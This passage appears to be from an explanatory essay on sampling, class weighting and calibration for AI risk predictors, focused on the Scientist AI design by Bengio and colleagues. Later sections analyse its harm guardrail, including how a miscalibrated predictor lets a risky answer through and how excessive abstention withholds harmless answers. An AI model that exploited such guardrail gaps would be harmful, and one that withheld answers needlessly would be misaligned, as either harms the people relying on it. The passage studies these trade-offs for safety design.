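from the log-odds of every answer. For a 1% risk sampled up to 50%, this is 0 − (−4.6), or about 4.6. An answer of 0.50 becomes 0.01, and an answer of 0.90 becomes 0.08. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (2021) builds the same kind of adjustment into training, including when the chance of keeping a case without the event depends on its other features.

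The correction requires the developers to know how they sampled, and it works best when the model can represent the truth. *Local case-control sampling* (2013) gives an invented example of people who eat oatmeal, some with a family history of a disease. When a model that is too simple is fitted to the full population, oatmeal appears to raise the odds of the disease roughly fourfold. When the same model is fitted after sampling by outcome, oatmeal appears to cut the odds by more than half. The sampling has changed which people the model fits best, and shifting all the log-odds by the same amount can't undo that.

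This distinction also limits how much of DRO can be applied to a predictor. Sagawa and colleagues define each group by both the misleading clue and the correct answer, such as "waterbird on land", so giving a group extra weight also gives extra weight to its answer. That does little harm when the photo clearly shows which bird it is. But a patient's findings often leave real doubt, and the extra weight would then distort the predicted probability.

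Training twice has a similar flaw. Suppose 10% of patients with certain findings have a disease, and the first network predicts that none do. The first network is wrong about the 10% who have it, so the second network sees those patients more often. If it sees them ten times as often, it learns a probability of 53% instead of 10%. Both studies measured whether a model chose the right category, not whether its probabilities were right. A predictor's developers should therefore group and weight questions by what the user asks, without looking at the answer.

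LawZero's overview of the Scientist AI states that a classifier trained in the standard way has no preference, but one that "artificially places double the weight on one class does have a preference". If developers double the weight on patients who had a reaction, the predictor leans towards predicting a reaction for a reason unrelated to the evidence. It estimates a true risk of 1% as about 2%, and one of 50% as 67%.

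Such an overestimate can do harm, though some developers might welcome it as a safety margin. A doctor who knows that a reaction can be fatal will already act on a small probability. If the predictor's estimate is too high, the doctor counts the stakes twice and may withhold a useful drug.

### What the Scientist AI paper requires for questions about harm

The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues requires safety questions to make up at least a share τ_s of the training, where τ_s is a positive number that the designers choose (Requirement 5.17). The designers also choose a harmful event H. Each safety question asks how probable H is if the system takes a certain action, such as releasing a particular answer. The safety questions must cover every question whose released answer could change the probability of H.

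A mixture with a reserved share a of at least τ_s would meet this minimum. But the paper states the requirement without giving a value for τ_s or a procedure for identifying or writing the questions. Deciding which answers could affect H is itself a difficult prediction, and the developers would need to make it before they have a trained predictor.

The requirement also applies only to safety questions as a whole. If τ_s is 0.1 and the training error is 0.0001, the average error on safety questions is at most 0.001. But if one harmful plan depends on just 1 in 10,000 of those questions, the bound on their error is 10, which guarantees nothing because a squared error can't exceed 1. The developers would need a minimum for each type of harm, as in the clinic's list.

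Safety questions may also need a finer measure of error. The guardrail, the check that the scaffold runs before it releases an answer, compares two log-odds:

increase in risk = log-odds of H if the system releases the answer − log-odds of H if it withholds the answer

If this increase is at least a threshold α, the system gives no prediction. Suppose α is 0.5, and releasing an answer would raise the probability of H from 0.01 to 0.02. The log-odds would rise by 0.70, so the guardrail should withhold the answer. If the predictor wrongly gives 0.01 both with and without the release, the guardrail releases the answer. Yet the squared error is only 0.0001, which a developer could easily overlook.

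### The cost of giving no answer

When training can't make an answer safe enough, the predictor can fall back on abstaining. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice and leads to inaction, but they say the threshold for abstaining needs a separate analysis when doing so has risks of its own.

A simple version of that analysis compares the harm from a seriously wrong answer with the harm from no answer. Suppose the first is 100 units and the second is 5, because the doctor can ask a colleague. The system should then answer only when the chance of a serious mistake is below 5%. For a night nurse with nobody to ask, getting no answer might do 40 units of harm, so the system should answer whenever the chance is below 40%.

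A log-odds threshold can also make the guardrail withhold many answers that pose little danger. Raising a risk from one in a million to two in a million increases the log-odds by 0.69, almost as much as raising it from 1% to 2%. With α at 0.5, the guardrail would withhold both answers. This may be sensible if H is a catastrophe, but it would be frustrating if H is a minor side effect.

The trade-off gets harder when the system answers many questions. Bengio and colleagues set a second limit, A_safe, on how much the system may raise the log-odds of H over its whole deployment. Many small increases could exceed this limit even if each one passes the guardrail. If the increases added up, a limit of 0.5 split equally over 1,000 answers would allow 0.0005 per answer. The paper leaves open how individual increases combine and how best to divide the limit.

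The guardrail also depends on the predictor's own estimate of risk, which is least reliable on rare questions. Developers could add a rule that doesn't depend on that estimate, such as referring a question to a person if its type appeared fewer than 1,000 times in training. The rule would mainly inconvenience people with unusual illnesses, and some of them would probably stop asking. A fixed list keeps their questions at a minimum share of training even as those questions disappear from the log.

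### Who decides what counts as harm?

In the Scientist AI design, the designer sets the stakes by choosing A_safe. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a normative threshold, and their theorem doesn't determine its value. Under a stricter threshold, more predictors count as dangerous, which may weaken the bound on the chance of training one. The designer also has to choose H, α and τ_s.

If developers set a type's stakes too low, they can leave it off the list. In the clinic example, the liver disease would then get 0.08% of the training instead of 1.08%, and its error would be 3.7 times as high. Listing every type doesn't solve the problem. If 2,000 types divide the reserved 20% equally, the disease gets 0.09% of the training, slightly less than the 0.1% it would get from demand alone. So the developers have to leave some types out or combine those that can share practice.

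Developers may not know which mistakes do the most damage. A hospital hears about a missed diagnosis when the patient comes back, but a patient who had an unnecessary operation may never learn that it was unnecessary. If the hospital bases its list of harmful mistakes on complaints, it will underrate the harm from unnecessary operations. Nurses, pharmacists and patients could each suggest mistakes for the list before training begins, though someone would still have to settle their disagreements.

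Misjudging the stakes when setting the training mix moves practice from one subject to another, but does not change the posterior that the predictor aims for. A similar mistake in the guardrail changes which answers people receive. For example, if H covers only missed diagnoses, the system can release an answer that leads to a needless operation, even when the predictor correctly forecasts the operation.
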